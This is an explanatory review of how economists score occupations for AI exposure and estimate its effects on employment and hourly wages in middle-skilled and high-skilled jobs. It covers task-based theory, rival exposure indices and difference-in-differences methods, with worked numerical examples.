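# Evidence on AI exposure, employment and hourly wages in middle-skilled and high-skilled occupations

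## Skill groups, tasks and what AI might do to them

Economists who study artificial intelligence (AI) and the labor market mostly compare occupations. They give each occupation an AI exposure score, which measures how much of its work AI could do or assist with, or how much of that work people already use AI for. Then they check whether jobs and pay have grown or shrunk in the more exposed occupations relative to the less exposed ones. The score alone does not determine whether workers gain or lose. A lawyer with software that drafts contracts might take on more clients, or the law firm might decide it needs fewer lawyers.

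Middle-skilled occupations are those in the middle of a ranking by education or pay, and include clerical, production and many sales jobs. High-skilled occupations are at the top and are mostly professional, technical and managerial. Computers helped the high-skilled group and hurt much of the middle, and economists disagree about whether AI will repeat or reverse that pattern.

### Occupations as bundles of tasks

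Autor, Levy and Murnane (2003), in *The Skill Content of Recent Technological Change*, proposed treating every job as a series of tasks and asking whether a computer could perform each one. A bookkeeper, for example, records transactions, adds up columns, chases suppliers over invoices that do not match and explains the accounts to the owner. A lawyer looks up precedents, drafts documents, advises clients and negotiates. They call a task routine if a machine can do it by following explicit programmed rules. Record-keeping and calculation are routine by that definition. Legal writing was nonroutine because nobody could write down the rules for it.

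New technology changes the demand for bookkeepers and lawyers by taking over some of their tasks, making their output cheaper so that customers buy more, and creating tasks that nobody did before.

AI can take over a task without taking over the whole job. *AI and jobs* (del Rio-Chanona, Ernst and colleagues, 2025) describes the standard model, in which a firm gives each task to the worker or the machine, whichever is cheaper, but needs all of the tasks done before it has anything to sell. If software does a bookkeeper's sums, someone still has to handle the invoices and explain the figures, so the effect on employment depends on how many bookkeepers those remaining tasks require.

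When software automates part of a job, the effect on demand for workers depends on how many new customers the lower price attracts. Suppose software cuts the bookkeeping for each client from ten hours a month to five, and the price falls with it. If the number of clients stays the same, demand for bookkeepers' hours halves. If it doubles, demand returns to its original level, and if it more than doubles, bookkeepers have more work than before, even though software now does half of the old job. Workers fare worst when a machine is only slightly cheaper than they are, because it displaces them but barely lowers the price, so few new customers make up for the lost work.

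New tasks help workers, which Acemoglu and Restrepo (2019), in *Automation and New Tasks*, call the reinstatement effect. They attribute the slow growth of US employment over the previous three decades to faster displacement, weaker reinstatement and slower productivity growth. Autor (2022), in *The Labor Market Impacts of Technological Change*, reports an estimate that more than 60% of US employment in 2018 was in job titles that did not exist in 1940. After 1980, new work appeared mainly in low-paid personal services for people without a degree and in professional, technical and managerial jobs for graduates.

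The same tool can help one occupation and hurt another. Autor's example is the spreadsheet, which let financial analysts do faster and deeper calculations but may have replaced routine bookkeepers.

A small model makes the consequences for pay explicit. Autor, Levy and Murnane write an economy's output as

$$Q = (L_R + C)^{1-\beta} L_N^{\beta}$$

where $L_R$ is routine labor, $L_N$ is nonroutine labor, $C$ is computer capital and $\beta$ is a number between 0 and 1. Routine labor and computers simply add together, so an employer will not pay a worker more for a unit of routine work than the price of the computer capital that does the same thing. When computers get cheaper, routine pay falls with them. Firms also buy more computer capital, which makes each unit of nonroutine work more productive and raises its pay. With $\beta = 1/2$, halving the price of computer capital halves the routine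 wage and doubles the nonroutine wage. Real labor markets are much messier than this, but the direction of both effects is the core of the theory.

Employment and pay can also move in opposite directions. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues summarize David Autor and Neil Thompson's argument that the effect depends on whether software takes over the easy or the expert parts of a job. If it removes the easy parts of bookkeeping, the remaining work requires more expertise, fewer people qualify, and the wage premium rises. If it does the expert part, more people qualify and the premium shrinks, although employment may grow. A study that measures only employment or only wages can therefore miss part of what happened to an occupation. Licensing complicates the argument for lawyers, because people must still be admitted to the bar even if a tool makes legal drafting easy.

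### Ways of ranking occupations by skill

Economists long measured the skill an occupation demanded by the average education of its workers, as Autor and Price (2013) recall in *The Changing Task Composition of the US Labor Market*. Average pay is another common measure. In *Inequality and Specialization*, Autor and Dorn (2010) rank occupations by mean wage and give each a percentile. The task approach instead sorts occupations by the content of the work: routine tasks, abstract tasks such as analysis, persuasion and management, and manual tasks that need eyesight and dexterity. This is not strictly a ranking of skill, because a task is a piece of work and a skill is something a worker has. In practice, though, abstract work is mostly near the top of the pay scale, routine work in the middle and nonroutine manual work near the bottom. Özgul, Fregin and colleagues (2024), in *High-skilled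 Human Workers in Non-Routine Jobs are Susceptible to AI Automation*, use the four levels of required skill in German statistics, which run from helpers to experts.

These methods agree about surgeons and cleaners. They disagree about plenty of jobs in between:

- Police officers and firefighters are service workers in the US census classification, alongside waiters and hairdressers. They have so much more education and pay than the other service workers that Autor and Dorn leave them out of their main definition of the group.
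- Truck driving shares a category with janitorial work in the 2003 task scheme, because both are nonroutine and manual. A long-haul driver usually earns a good deal more than a janitor.
- Mechanics and other production, craft and repair workers earned about 28% more per hour in 1980 than the group made up of technicians, sales workers and administrative staff, on Autor and Dorn's figures. By 2005 the gap had almost vanished. A ranking by pay therefore depends on the year, and a ranking by schooling would generally put the office worker ahead in both.

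So "middle-skilled" in one study need not mean the same people as in another, and a result is hard to interpret without its definition.

A worker's age and seniority are separate from the skill level of the occupation. A 25-year-old in the first year at a law firm is a junior worker in a high-skilled occupation, while a bookkeeper with thirty years of practice is a senior worker in a middle-skilled one. Autor's long-run earnings series separate education, in five levels, from potential experience, in four bands. Studies of AI should also keep them apart. If law firms stopped hiring new graduates, that would be important evidence about entry to a high-skilled occupation, but it would not show that lawyers in general were doing worse, or how bookkeepers were faring.

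### What computers did to the middle

The older account of technology and inequality focuses on education. In 1974 the Dutch economist Jan Tinbergen described a race between technology, which raises the demand for educated workers, and schools and universities, which raise the supply. The pay gap between more and less educated workers widens when demand grows faster than supply. The demand side is usually called skill-biased technological change, meaning that new technology helps workers more the more skilled they are. The theory accounts well for the pay advantage of US college graduates, which shrank in the 1970s as their numbers surged and grew in the 1980s when college attainment among the young leveled off.

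It explains falls in real earnings less well. In its simplest version, new technology leaves no worker worse off. Yet Autor reports that between 1979 and 2017 the real weekly earnings of men in full-time work fell by 21% among those with only a high school diploma and by 25% among those without one, while they rose by 43% among men with a postgraduate degree. Women's real earnings rose at every level of education, though only slightly among the least educated. Less-educated workers had become scarcer over the period, which should have raised their relative pay.

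The other difficulty is that jobs were disappearing from the middle of the pay range. Economists call this job polarization, in which high-paid and low-paid occupations grow while those in between shrink. The task framework explains it. Computers took over rule-based work in offices and factories, helped professionals and managers by making information easier to obtain, and had little effect on the work of cleaners and care workers. Autor and Dorn's US figures show the shift. The wages below are converted from average logarithms, so they describe a typical worker better than a simple mean would.

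| Occupation group | Share of hours worked, 1980 | Share of hours worked, 2005 | Hourly wage, 1980 (2004 dollars) | Hourly wage, 2005 (2004 dollars) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Managers and professionals | 23.8% | 30.4% | $17.60 | $24.30 |
| Technicians, sales, administrative | 28.9% | 29.5% | $11.90 | $15.20 |
| Production, craft, repair | 14.3% | 11.9% | $15.30 | $15.30 |
| Operators and laborers | 19.2% | 12.6% | $12.10 | $12.60 |
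| Service occupations | 11.0% | 14.3% | $8.70 | $10.30 |

The losses are clearest in factory work. The share of technicians, sales and administrative workers rose by about 10% a decade between 1950 and 1980, then levelled off. But that row combines clerks with technicians, so it probably hides some of the clerical decline.

The timing suggests that computers contributed to this change. Autor, Levy and Murnane found that rapidly computerizing industries moved away from routine tasks, that the link was weak in the 1960s, before computers were common, and that the shift sped up in each later decade. Autor and Dorn compared commuting zones, groups of US counties that each function as one local labor market. After 1980, places that had started with more routine jobs adopted more personal computers, and a growing share of their workers without a degree ended up in service jobs. Between 1950 and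 1970, the relationship between routine jobs and growth in service jobs was negative. Weaker unions, a falling real minimum wage and foreign competition also played a part in these decades.

Employment can polarize without wages doing the same. A clerk who loses an office job may take one in a restaurant or a care home, and if enough workers do this, they hold down pay at the bottom. The framework predicts that middle-tier employment shrinks, but not whether wages fall more in the middle or at the bottom.

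Deming, Ong and Summers (2024), in *Technological Disruption in the US Labor Market*, conclude that the US labor market has recently stopped polarizing, with employment declining in both low-paid and middle-paid jobs and growing in high-paid ones. This looks more like the older account of skill-biased change.

### Rival expectations for AI

AI may put pressure on high-skilled work that conventional software could not automate. Conventional software needs rules, and lawyers, managers and analysts rely heavily on knowledge that they cannot put into rules. AI systems can learn from examples without explicit rules. Autor gives the example of defining a chair. A definition strict enough to exclude tables tends to exclude stools as well, but a system that learns from labeled pictures can recognize chairs without any definition. If the same holds for drafting a contract or assessing a loan, then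 nonroutine work is no longer well protected from automation. High-skilled occupations do tend to score higher on AI exposure, and Autor thought that even people with a bachelor's degree but no postgraduate training might find AI doing their main tasks. A loose precedent is the US high school graduates of around 1900, an educated elite who earned a large wage premium as bookkeepers and clerks. That premium has since mostly disappeared.

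Deming and colleagues expect something closer to a repeat of the earlier squeeze on middle-skilled jobs. They think AI will prolong the decline of back-office administrative jobs, while management and business operations keep growing. Pricing algorithms and automated scheduling may also reduce employment in sales and administrative support. They are optimistic about professionals because firms may want almost unlimited amounts of good ideas and careful analysis, so cheaper analysis leads firms to expect more from their staff.

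The two sides can agree about which tasks AI can do and still disagree about the outcome. A business closes its books once a month and would not do so more often if the cost halved. It is much less clear whether it would buy far more legal advice at half the price. Even if it did, the extra demand would help lawyers only if some of the work still required them. In 2022 Autor was confident that the most skilled workers would keep benefiting, partly because he expected artificial general intelligence, AI with the full range of human abilities, to be decades away. That premise is much weaker in late 2026. Both sides could also be right, with clerks and lawyers coming under pressure at the same time.

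### Hourly wages and other measures of pay

Surveys often do not record hourly wages directly, so researchers calculate them. Autor and Dorn divide a year's wage and salary income by the number of weeks worked times the usual weekly hours, so any mistake people make about their hours makes the calculated wage wrong too. They also leave out the self-employed, such as lawyers in solo practice and freelance bookkeepers. The highest wages are also imprecise, because census files cap the highest incomes and researchers have to guess the incomes above the cap.

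Annual earnings depend on both the hourly wage and the number of hours worked. A bookkeeper who earns $25 an hour and works 40 hours a week for 50 weeks makes $50,000. If the week is reduced to 32 hours, annual earnings fall to $40,000, though the hourly wage is unchanged. Some researchers limit this problem by studying only people who work full-time all year, but this excludes anyone whose employer has cut their hours below full-time.

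Base salary is the fixed pay in an employment contract, before bonuses, overtime or company shares. For high-skilled workers, it may not reflect changes in hourly wages or total pay. A lawyer with a base salary of $150,000 earns $75 an hour if she works 2,000 hours a year, but $60 an hour if she works 2,500. Her base salary would also stay the same if her bonus were canceled.

Advertised pay is the amount, often a range, that an employer lists in a job posting. It can change quickly when employers change their minds about what a job is worth. But it covers only postings that mention pay, it may differ from what the person hired negotiates, and it leaves out people already doing the work.

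## How occupations are scored for AI exposure

Researchers usually score an occupation's AI exposure by starting from O\*NET, a US Department of Labor database that lists the tasks and abilities involved in about a thousand occupations. They score each task or ability, then average the scores for each occupation. Depending on the method, office clerks rank among the most exposed workers in the economy or below wastewater plant operators.

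### Matching AI to abilities and patents

Felten, Raj and Seamans published their score in 2021, before ChatGPT existed. *Helping People Choose Careers in the Age of AI* (Steele and Cruz, 2026) describes how they built it. They chose ten applications in which AI was improving quickly, including reading comprehension, image recognition, translation and strategy games. They asked 2,000 American crowd workers, 200 for each application, whether that application could be used for each of 52 human abilities in O\*NET. An occupation's score is the average exposure of the abilities it needs, with more weight on the important ones.

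Suppose there were only two abilities, written comprehension with an exposure of 0.8 and manual dexterity with an exposure of 0.2. A lawyer whose job is 90% comprehension and 10% dexterity would score 0.74, and a machinist with the opposite mix would score 0.26. The real scores are rescaled so that the average occupation gets zero, so they rank occupations but do not measure what share of a job is exposed. Because verbal abilities score high under this method, lawyers and teachers do too, and genetic counselors and financial examiners have the two highest scores.

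Webb (2020) instead extracted verb-object pairs, such as "detect fault", from the titles of AI patents and looked for similar pairs in O\*NET's task descriptions. An occupation scores higher the more its tasks overlap with the patents. Wastewater treatment operators and civil engineering technicians score highest. Steele and Cruz suggest this is because inventors patent robots and scientific instruments, while much of the software built on chatbots is hard to patent. Webb's score therefore probably misses much of what AI now does in offices. Schaal (2025), in *A theory-based AI automation exposure index*, reports a correlation of only 0.31 between Webb's scores and Felten's, where 1 would be perfect agreement.

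### Rating whether a language model saves time

The most widely used score comes from Eloundou, Manning and colleagues (2023), in *GPTs are GPTs*. Most of them worked at OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT. For each of 19,265 O\*NET tasks, they asked whether a large language model, the kind of AI system behind ChatGPT, could at least halve the time the task takes without lowering its quality. A task is directly exposed if the model alone could save that much time. Some tasks are exposed only with added software, such as a tool that lets the model search a company's own files. The rest are not exposed. Human annotators and OpenAI's GPT-4 model both rated the tasks.

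Their preferred score, beta, counts the software-dependent tasks at half weight:

$$\beta = D + \tfrac{1}{2}S$$

where $D$ is the share of tasks that are directly exposed and $S$ is the share exposed only with added software. Take an invented occupation with 20 equally weighted tasks, of which 6 are directly exposed and 8 need software. Then $D$ is 0.30, $S$ is 0.40, and beta is 0.30 + 0.20 = 0.50. Two companion scores differ only in the weight. Alpha ignores the software-dependent tasks and gives 0.30, while gamma counts them in full and gives 0.70.

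The weight matters a lot. Eloundou and colleagues estimated that a language model alone could substantially speed up about 15% of all US work tasks, and that the figure rises to between 47% and 56% with added software. It can also reverse the order of two occupations. Here is another invented case, again with 20 tasks per job:

| Weight on software-dependent tasks | Clerical job (10 direct, 2 with software) | Professional job (4 direct, 12 with software) |
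|---|---|---|
| 0 (alpha) | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| 0.5 (beta) | 0.55 | 0.50 |
| 1 (gamma) | 0.60 | 0.80 |

The clerk is more exposed than the professional at any weight below 0.6, and the order reverses above it. Mouchel, Bouquet and Sheffi (2026), in *Who Counts as Exposed?*, argue that no data can settle the right weight, because it reflects how much credit to give to software that nobody has built yet. Henseke, Davies and colleagues (2026), in *Nine Raters, One Index*, sought a partial answer by estimating which weight best fits British workers' own reports of using AI. For most versions of their index, the best-fitting weight was below one half, often around a third, but the estimates were imprecise and the fitted weights predicted AI use no better than one half did. The weight of one half is therefore a convention, though not an obviously bad one.

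The ratings also depend on when they were made. Annotators in 2023 had early versions of ChatGPT in mind. In 2026, Mouchel and colleagues wrote new instructions for rating the same kind of tasks, and assumed an assistant that can browse the web and work inside ordinary office programs. Some tasks that needed added software in 2023 are therefore probably directly exposed now. Yet Mouchel and colleagues note that economists still use the 2023 scores in employment studies in 2026.

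Beta also makes no attempt to separate tools that help workers from tools that replace them.

### Counting what people ask AI to do

Some measures of exposure use records of how people use AI, which avoids guessing what AI could do. Anthropic, which makes the AI assistant Claude, publishes such records as the Anthropic Economic Index. For the original version, *Which Economic Tasks are Performed with AI?* (Handa, Tamkin and colleagues, 2025) used an automated system to match conversations with Claude to O\*NET tasks and to sort them by how the person and Claude worked together.

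Two of the five patterns count as automation use. In these, the person hands Claude the whole task and either does nothing more or only passes back small corrections. The other three count as complementary use, which Anthropic calls augmentation. In these, the person asks Claude to check finished work, asks it to explain something, or refines a piece of work with it over several turns. For example, a bookkeeper who pastes in a month of receipts and asks for a finished ledger is automating the task, while asking Claude to look for errors in a ledger she has already made is complementary use.

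The balance between automation and complementary use depends on who is using Claude. Appel, McCrory and colleagues (2025), in *Anthropic Economic Index report*, found that automation was the more common pattern for 47% of tasks on Claude's own website and app, and for 97% among businesses that had built Claude into their software. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (2026) assigns each task to whichever kind of use is more common, so a small difference can decide the label. One task counts as complementary because 48.2% of its conversations were complementary and 47.9% were automation.

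Massenkoff and McCrory turned these records into an occupational score for Anthropic in 2026. The score for a task is

$$r = \mathbf{1}[\text{uses} \geq 100] \times \mathbf{1}[\beta \geq 0.5] \times (0.5 + 0.5a)$$

where each bracket equals 1 if the condition holds and 0 if it does not, and $a$ is the share of the task's use that is automation. A task with 300 recorded uses, half of them automation, scores 0.75 if Eloundou and colleagues rated it as exposed. If they did not, it scores zero however often people bring it to Claude. A task that people use Claude for only in complementary ways scores 0.5. An occupation's score is the average over its tasks, weighted by the estimated time each one takes.

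So this measure is less independent of the 2023 ratings than it looks. It is also sparse. Mouchel and colleagues find that only 7.6% of the tasks they could match score above zero. Some of the zeros are accurate, but others reflect work that people do with a different AI product. Many lawyers, for example, use specialist legal services that Anthropic's records do not cover.

Steele and Cruz built a usage score without the 2023 ratings, combining records of Claude use with published data on ChatGPT. Database and business intelligence specialists rank highest. They found that jobs in which people often used Claude as a helper paid up to $7,000 a year more than jobs in which people often delegated to it. This is weak evidence that AI complements professionals more than clerks, because the salaries date from 2022, before Claude could have affected them, and the records do not separate use at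 work from use at home.

### Asking what AI could learn

AI's current abilities may be a poor guide to which jobs it will affect next. In *What Jobs Can AI Learn?*, Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink (2026) instead scored each task by how easily developers could train AI to do it through reinforcement learning, in which a system practices a task repeatedly and is rewarded for doing well. Developers rely heavily on this method to improve their models. It works best when a computer can simulate the task and check the result.

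Their AI annotator first decided whether a task needs a physical body. About 44% of tasks did, and those scored zero. It rated the rest from 1 to 10 on eight properties, such as how easily someone could verify the result and how quickly feedback arrives. If $\bar{S}$ is the average of the eight ratings, the task's score is

$$\frac{\bar{S} - 1}{9} \times 100$$

so an average rating of 7 gives about 67. An occupation's score is the average over its tasks, with more weight on the important ones.

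Clerks dominate the top of this ranking, with data entry keyers scoring 76, payroll clerks 75 and order clerks 74. By broad group, computer and mathematical occupations average 56, office and administrative support 53, and business and financial occupations 50, against 8 for construction. Power plant operators and railroad conductors also score well above their position on beta. They do little writing, but they can quickly tell from instruments whether they have made the right decision. Chief executives and microbiologists score lower than beta would suggest, because an executive's strategy is hard to grade automatically and microbiologists do much of their work at a laboratory bench.

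### Clerks, factory workers and professionals on each score

Steele and Cruz compared several measures by type of work, and the table combines their results with the findings above. The Eloundou row uses a variant of that score that rates how fully a language model could automate a task. This variant tracks beta closely.

| Score | Office and sales work | Production and other physical work | Professional work |
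|---|---|---|---|
| Felten (abilities) | Office jobs below business and analytical jobs | Low | Highest, especially law, teaching and finance |
| Webb (patents) | Relatively low | High | High in engineering and science, lower in teaching |
| Eloundou (language model ratings) | High, with telephone operators and telemarketers at the top | Low | High for writing and programming, lower for science-heavy jobs |
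| Steele and Cruz (observed usage) | Office jobs lower than on the Eloundou score | Low | High for data specialists and teachers |
| Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink (reinforcement learning) | Very high for clerks | Mostly low, but high for control-room jobs | High in computing and business, lower for executives and laboratory scientists |

The scores also differ in how they relate to pay. In Steele and Cruz's comparison, exposure rises with salary on the Felten, Webb, Eloundou and usage scores, most steeply on Felten's. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues likewise found that exposure measures converge on high-wage jobs. Two older scores do not rise with salary. Frey and Osborne (2017) estimated the probability that a machine could take over a whole job, and their score falls sharply with salary. They assumed that creative and social work would be hard to automate, but language models have since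 undermined that assumption, at least for creative work. Brynjolfsson, Mitchell and Rock (2018) scored tasks for their suitability for machine learning and gave lower scores to those where mistakes would have serious consequences. Their score has no relationship with salary.

The average reinforcement-learning score rises from 34.2 in the lowest-paid tenth of US jobs to a modest peak of 42.7 in the eighth tenth, which is upper-middle pay, then falls to 39.0 in the highest-paid tenth. The score is highest for mid-level staff and lowest for executives. When Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink accounted for seniority, they found no clear relationship between the score and salary.

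Even if AI exposure scores rise with pay on average, many middle-skilled workers can still score near the top. Telemarketers, for example, are highly exposed but not well paid. Surgeons are well paid and work in healthcare, the field where Steele and Cruz most often found high pay combined with low exposure. The average relationship between pay and exposure combines these cases, so we can infer little from it about clerks in particular.

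Agreement between scores can also be misleading. Across all occupations, the reinforcement-learning score has a correlation of 0.91 with beta, but much of this agreement comes from tasks that need a physical body, which get low exposure on both scores. When Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink dropped those tasks, the correlation fell to 0.38, and the correlation with the human-rated version of beta was slightly negative, at −0.10. The overall agreement is therefore little help in comparing clerks with lawyers, since both work at desks.

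### Nine AI raters in Britain

Language models now do much of the rating, so a researcher's choice of model could affect the scores. Henseke and colleagues had the same British jobs rated by nine models from OpenAI, Google and the Chinese GLM series, spanning several generations.

Each model rated 44 work activities, such as writing long documents or lifting heavy objects, in each of 25 groups of occupations. It estimated the probability that AI, either alone or with added tools, would save at least a quarter of the time each activity takes in each group. Henseke and colleagues then weighted the ratings by how important the activities were in each job, according to 5,784 workers surveyed in 2023 and 2024. Exposure that needs added tools gets half weight, as in beta. They repeated every analysis separately with each of the nine models' ratings.

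This table shows where each skill group sits in the exposure ranking, on a scale from 0 to 100:

| Occupation group | Average position | Range across the nine raters |
|---|---|---|
| Higher managers, professionals, technicians | 69 | 67–72 |
| Lower managers, associate professionals, clerical workers | 65 | 62–68 |
| Skilled trades, personal services, some sales or customer service jobs | 29 | 27–31 |
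| Machine operatives, elementary jobs, other sales or customer service jobs | 14 | 12–15 |

The upper two groups score 37 points above the lower two on average, and every rater puts the gap at 31 or more. The small gap between the upper two is less certain, and two raters reverse it. Clerical workers' group scores almost as high as the professionals, while skilled tradespeople, who are also middle-skilled on many definitions, score far lower. A middle-skilled category made up half of office workers at 65 and half of tradespeople at 29 would average 47, which is 18 points too low for the office workers and 18 too high for the tradespeople.

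The raters rank jobs similarly, with correlations between pairs of raters from 0.74 to 0.92, but they agree much less about how exposed jobs are in absolute terms. Switching between versions of Google's model altered the ranking about as much as switching to another company's model. The share of British jobs scoring above 0.5 ranges from less than 0.1% to 38%, depending only on the model. Because the shares vary so much, headlines about the percentage of jobs that are "highly exposed" deserve little weight, and Henseke and colleagues use only the rankings in their estimates.

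There is some evidence that the exposure rankings reflect actual AI use. Between late 2023 and the first half of 2024, the estimated share of workers using AI software rose from 31% to 47% in the most exposed fifth of jobs but did not rise in the least exposed fifth.

The choice of rater hardly changes the estimates for pay. Henseke and colleagues followed the hourly pay of about 280,000 employees from 2017 to early 2026 and compared occupations at roughly the 29th and 81st percentiles of exposure. Pay in the more exposed occupations, relative to the less exposed ones, was about 2% lower from 2023 on than in 2022, and scores from all nine raters led to similar estimates. But the pay advantage of exposed occupations had already been shrinking before ChatGPT, so AI need not be the cause.

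After 2022, employers posted about 13% fewer new job adverts in more exposed occupations, for a similar difference in exposure, and the direction was again the same for all nine raters. However, people can do most exposed jobs from home. When Henseke and colleagues allowed for separate changes in demand for such jobs, the average estimate became positive and statistically indistinguishable from zero. The estimates were clearly positive for seven raters and slightly below zero for two. A researcher who had used only one model's ratings could have reported, with great apparent precision, that exposure increased hiring or that it made no difference.

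Exposure and remote work have a correlation of 0.82 across occupations, so accounting for remote work removes most of the variation in exposure. The estimate then depends on the small remainder, where the raters disagree most. Disagreement between raters made up 98% of the uncertainty in that estimate, compared with about 5% in the estimate for pay.

### How a score can change the comparison between skill groups

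Random errors in a score usually make a relationship look weaker than it is. In the simplest textbook case, the estimated effect equals the true effect multiplied by the score's reliability, which is the share of its variation that is not noise. Henseke and colleagues report a reliability of 0.75 for a single AI rater and 0.96 for the average of all nine. If those figures carried over to occupation scores, a true 4% fall in pay would be estimated as 3% with one rater and about 3.8% with nine.

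Errors that differ between skill groups are more troublesome because they can create or hide a gap between those groups. The 44 activities in the British survey cover about 36% of professionals' working time, 29% of administrative workers' and 17% of machine operators', so the scores for factory work are based on a small part of what those workers do. Usage records have a similar problem with lawyers. When Mouchel and colleagues adjusted their own ratings to fit observed Claude use, exposure shifted toward legal, financial and analytical work and toward higher wages. The adjusted ratings may be more accurate, or they may reflect who subscribes to Claude.

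The choice of score can reverse a result. Suppose clerical employment falls by 5% over some period while engineering employment grows by 5%. Clerks rank near the top on the reinforcement-learning score, so a researcher using it to compare these two groups would conclude that exposed occupations lost jobs. Engineers are more exposed than clerks on Webb's score, so a researcher using that score would conclude from the same employment figures that exposed occupations gained jobs.

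Steele and Cruz respond to such disagreements by averaging five scores. Averaging reduces the effect of any one method's quirks, but it combines patents, crowd workers' opinions and chat records into a number that is hard to interpret. Running the comparison separately with each score, to see whether the answer changes, is probably more informative. Even that would not catch a mistake that all the scores share. Language models were presumably trained on many articles about which jobs AI threatens, and if those articles overstate the risk to professionals, nine raters could agree closely on scores that are too high for those jobs.

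## How exposure scores become estimates for each skill group

Suppose employment in exposed and unexposed occupations grew as follows over three years (the numbers are invented):

| Skill group | Exposed occupations | Unexposed occupations | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Middle-skilled | −2% | +4% | −6 points |
| High-skilled | +3% | +5% | −2 points |

Exposed occupations did worse in both groups, and the gap is 4 points wider for middle-skilled jobs, so the skill difference is −4.

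The high-skilled gap is negative even though exposed high-skilled jobs grew. *Young Workers in Jobs Exposed to Generative Artificial Intelligence* (Meng and Chen, 2026) gives a real example of a negative gap, though it compares age groups instead of skill groups. It uses the Current Population Survey (CPS), the monthly household survey behind the official US unemployment rate. Employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in highly exposed jobs fell by about 12% relative to other jobs and to older workers, but the number of young people in those exposed jobs barely changed.

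### The standard regression

A regression makes the same comparison across hundreds of occupations at once, and it can take account of other differences between them:

$$\Delta y_o = \alpha + \beta E_o + \gamma M_o + \theta (E_o \times M_o) + \lambda' X_o + \varepsilon_o$$

Here $\Delta y_o$ is the long difference for occupation $o$, the change in log employment or log hourly wages between a start date and an end date. Economists use logarithms because small changes in them are close to percentage changes, so a change of 0.01, or one log point, is about 1%. $E_o$ is the exposure score, $M_o$ is 1 for middle-skilled occupations and 0 for high-skilled ones, $X_o$ is a set of controls, and $\varepsilon_o$ is everything else that affected the occupation.

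If exposure is simply 0 or 1 and there are no controls, the coefficients reproduce the table:

- $\alpha = 5$ is the growth of unexposed high-skilled jobs.
- $\beta = -2$ is the exposure gap among high-skilled jobs.
- $\gamma = -1$ is the difference between middle-skilled and high-skilled growth among unexposed jobs.
- $\theta = -4$ is the skill difference.

In this equation, $\beta$ is the gap for high-skilled jobs only, not the average gap across all jobs. The gap for middle-skilled jobs is $\beta + \theta = -6$.

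Real scores are graded, so $\beta$ is the difference in growth associated with one more unit of exposure, usually one standard deviation. Dominski, Boes and Lee (2025), in *Advancing AI Capabilities and Evolving Labor Outcomes*, measured how much each occupation's exposure rose as AI advanced from older machine learning to AI agents, and compared this with changes in the CPS between the first half of 2023 and the first half of 2026. One standard deviation is about 12 points on their 100-point scale, roughly the gap between the average office job and the average computer job. For each extra standard deviation, the number of workers without a bachelor's degree fell by 5.3 log points relative to less exposed occupations. The most and least exposed quarters of occupations are about 2.6 standard deviations apart, so if the relationship is linear, the difference in employment growth for these workers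 is about 14 log points.

Dominski and colleagues define skill by the worker's own education, so a legal secretary with a degree counts as a graduate. They run a separate regression for each education group, and the difference between two groups' estimates corresponds to $\theta$.

They control for twelve measures of each occupation's workforce at the start date, covering age, sex, race, education and region, so they compare occupations that employed similar people. The timing matters because a control that AI itself changes can absorb part of AI's effect. For example, if AI led firms to have clerical staff work from home, controlling for the growth of remote work would hide part of AI's effect on jobs or wages.

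Changes in who is employed can also distort the wage estimates. If a firm dismisses its lowest-paid clerks, the average wage of its clerks rises even though nobody has had a raise. Researchers try to remove this composition effect by controlling for the characteristics of individual workers.

Researchers who compare places use much the same equation and calculate each place's exposure from its mix of jobs. Economists call this a shift-share design.

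### Using more than two dates

With data for many years, researchers usually write the comparison as

$$y_{ot} = a_o + d_t + \gamma M_o P_t + \beta E_o P_t + \theta E_o M_o P_t + \varepsilon_{ot}$$

where $P_t$ is 0 before the AI tools arrived and 1 afterwards. The occupation effect $a_o$ absorbs permanent differences, such as lawyers always earning more than bookkeepers. The year effect $d_t$ absorbs anything that moves all occupations equally. This is difference-in-differences, and with only two dates and no controls it gives exactly the same $\beta$ and $\theta$ as the long difference. *Who Uses AI?* (2026) uses a version without the skill terms, which it describes as common in research on AI and labor, with 2022 as the "before" year and 2023 and 2024 as the "after" years.

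An event study has a separate coefficient for each year. Within one skill group, the equation is

$$y_{ot} = a_o + d_t + \sum_{s \neq 2022} \beta_s \left(E_o \times \mathbf{1}[t = s]\right) + \varepsilon_{ot}$$

where the bracket equals 1 only in year $s$. Each $\beta_s$ compares the exposure gap in year $s$ with the gap in 2022. If $\beta_{2019}$ is +3 and $\beta_{2025}$ is −6, exposed occupations lost 3 points of relative growth between 2019 and 2022 and another 6 by 2025. A single before-and-after estimate would not reveal the earlier loss.

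### When the estimate is an effect of AI

A gap measures the effect of AI only if, without AI, more and less exposed occupations of the same skill level would have grown alike. Economists call this the parallel trends assumption. Rambachan and Roth (2022), in *A More Credible Approach to Parallel Trends*, split each event-study coefficient into two parts:

$$\beta_s = \tau_s + \delta_s$$

where $\tau_s$ is the causal effect and $\delta_s$ is the difference in growth that would have appeared anyway. The data reveal only the sum. Before the AI tools existed $\tau_s$ should be zero, so the early coefficients measure $\delta_s$ alone. If they are close to zero, there is no visible pre-trend, and the assumption looks more plausible.

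Estimating the skill difference $\theta$ requires a weaker assumption than estimating the gap for either group. If rising interest rates cut growth by 2 points in exposed occupations at both skill levels, both gaps would be wrong by 2 points, but the difference between them would still be right. The difference would also be wrong if the confounder had a stronger effect in one group, which is quite likely for something like remote work.

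Suppose that in the invented example the middle-skilled gap had already widened by 4 points over the three years before AI arrived. If it would have widened by another 4 points without AI, only −6 − (−4) = −2 points can be attributed to AI. If the high-skilled gap had been stable before AI, its estimate stays at −2. The skill difference is then −2 − (−2) = 0, so the example no longer provides evidence that AI was worse for middle-skilled jobs.

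Subtracting the old trend also requires a strong assumption, especially when there are few earlier periods, as David McKenzie points out in the World Bank's *Revisiting the Difference-in-Differences Parallel Trends Assumption*. Rambachan and Roth instead calculate a range of effects from a stated limit on the departure from parallel trends. If the middle-skilled gap would have widened by between 2 and 6 points without AI, the effect of AI is between −4 and 0. If we assume only that the later departure from parallel trends was no bigger than the earlier one, in either direction, the middle-skilled effect is between −10 and −2, and the skill difference is between −8 and 0. Sampling error would widen both ranges. The conclusion that AI reduced middle-skilled employment holds unless the later departure was at least one and a half times the earlier one, but the skill difference could be zero if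 the two departures were the same size.

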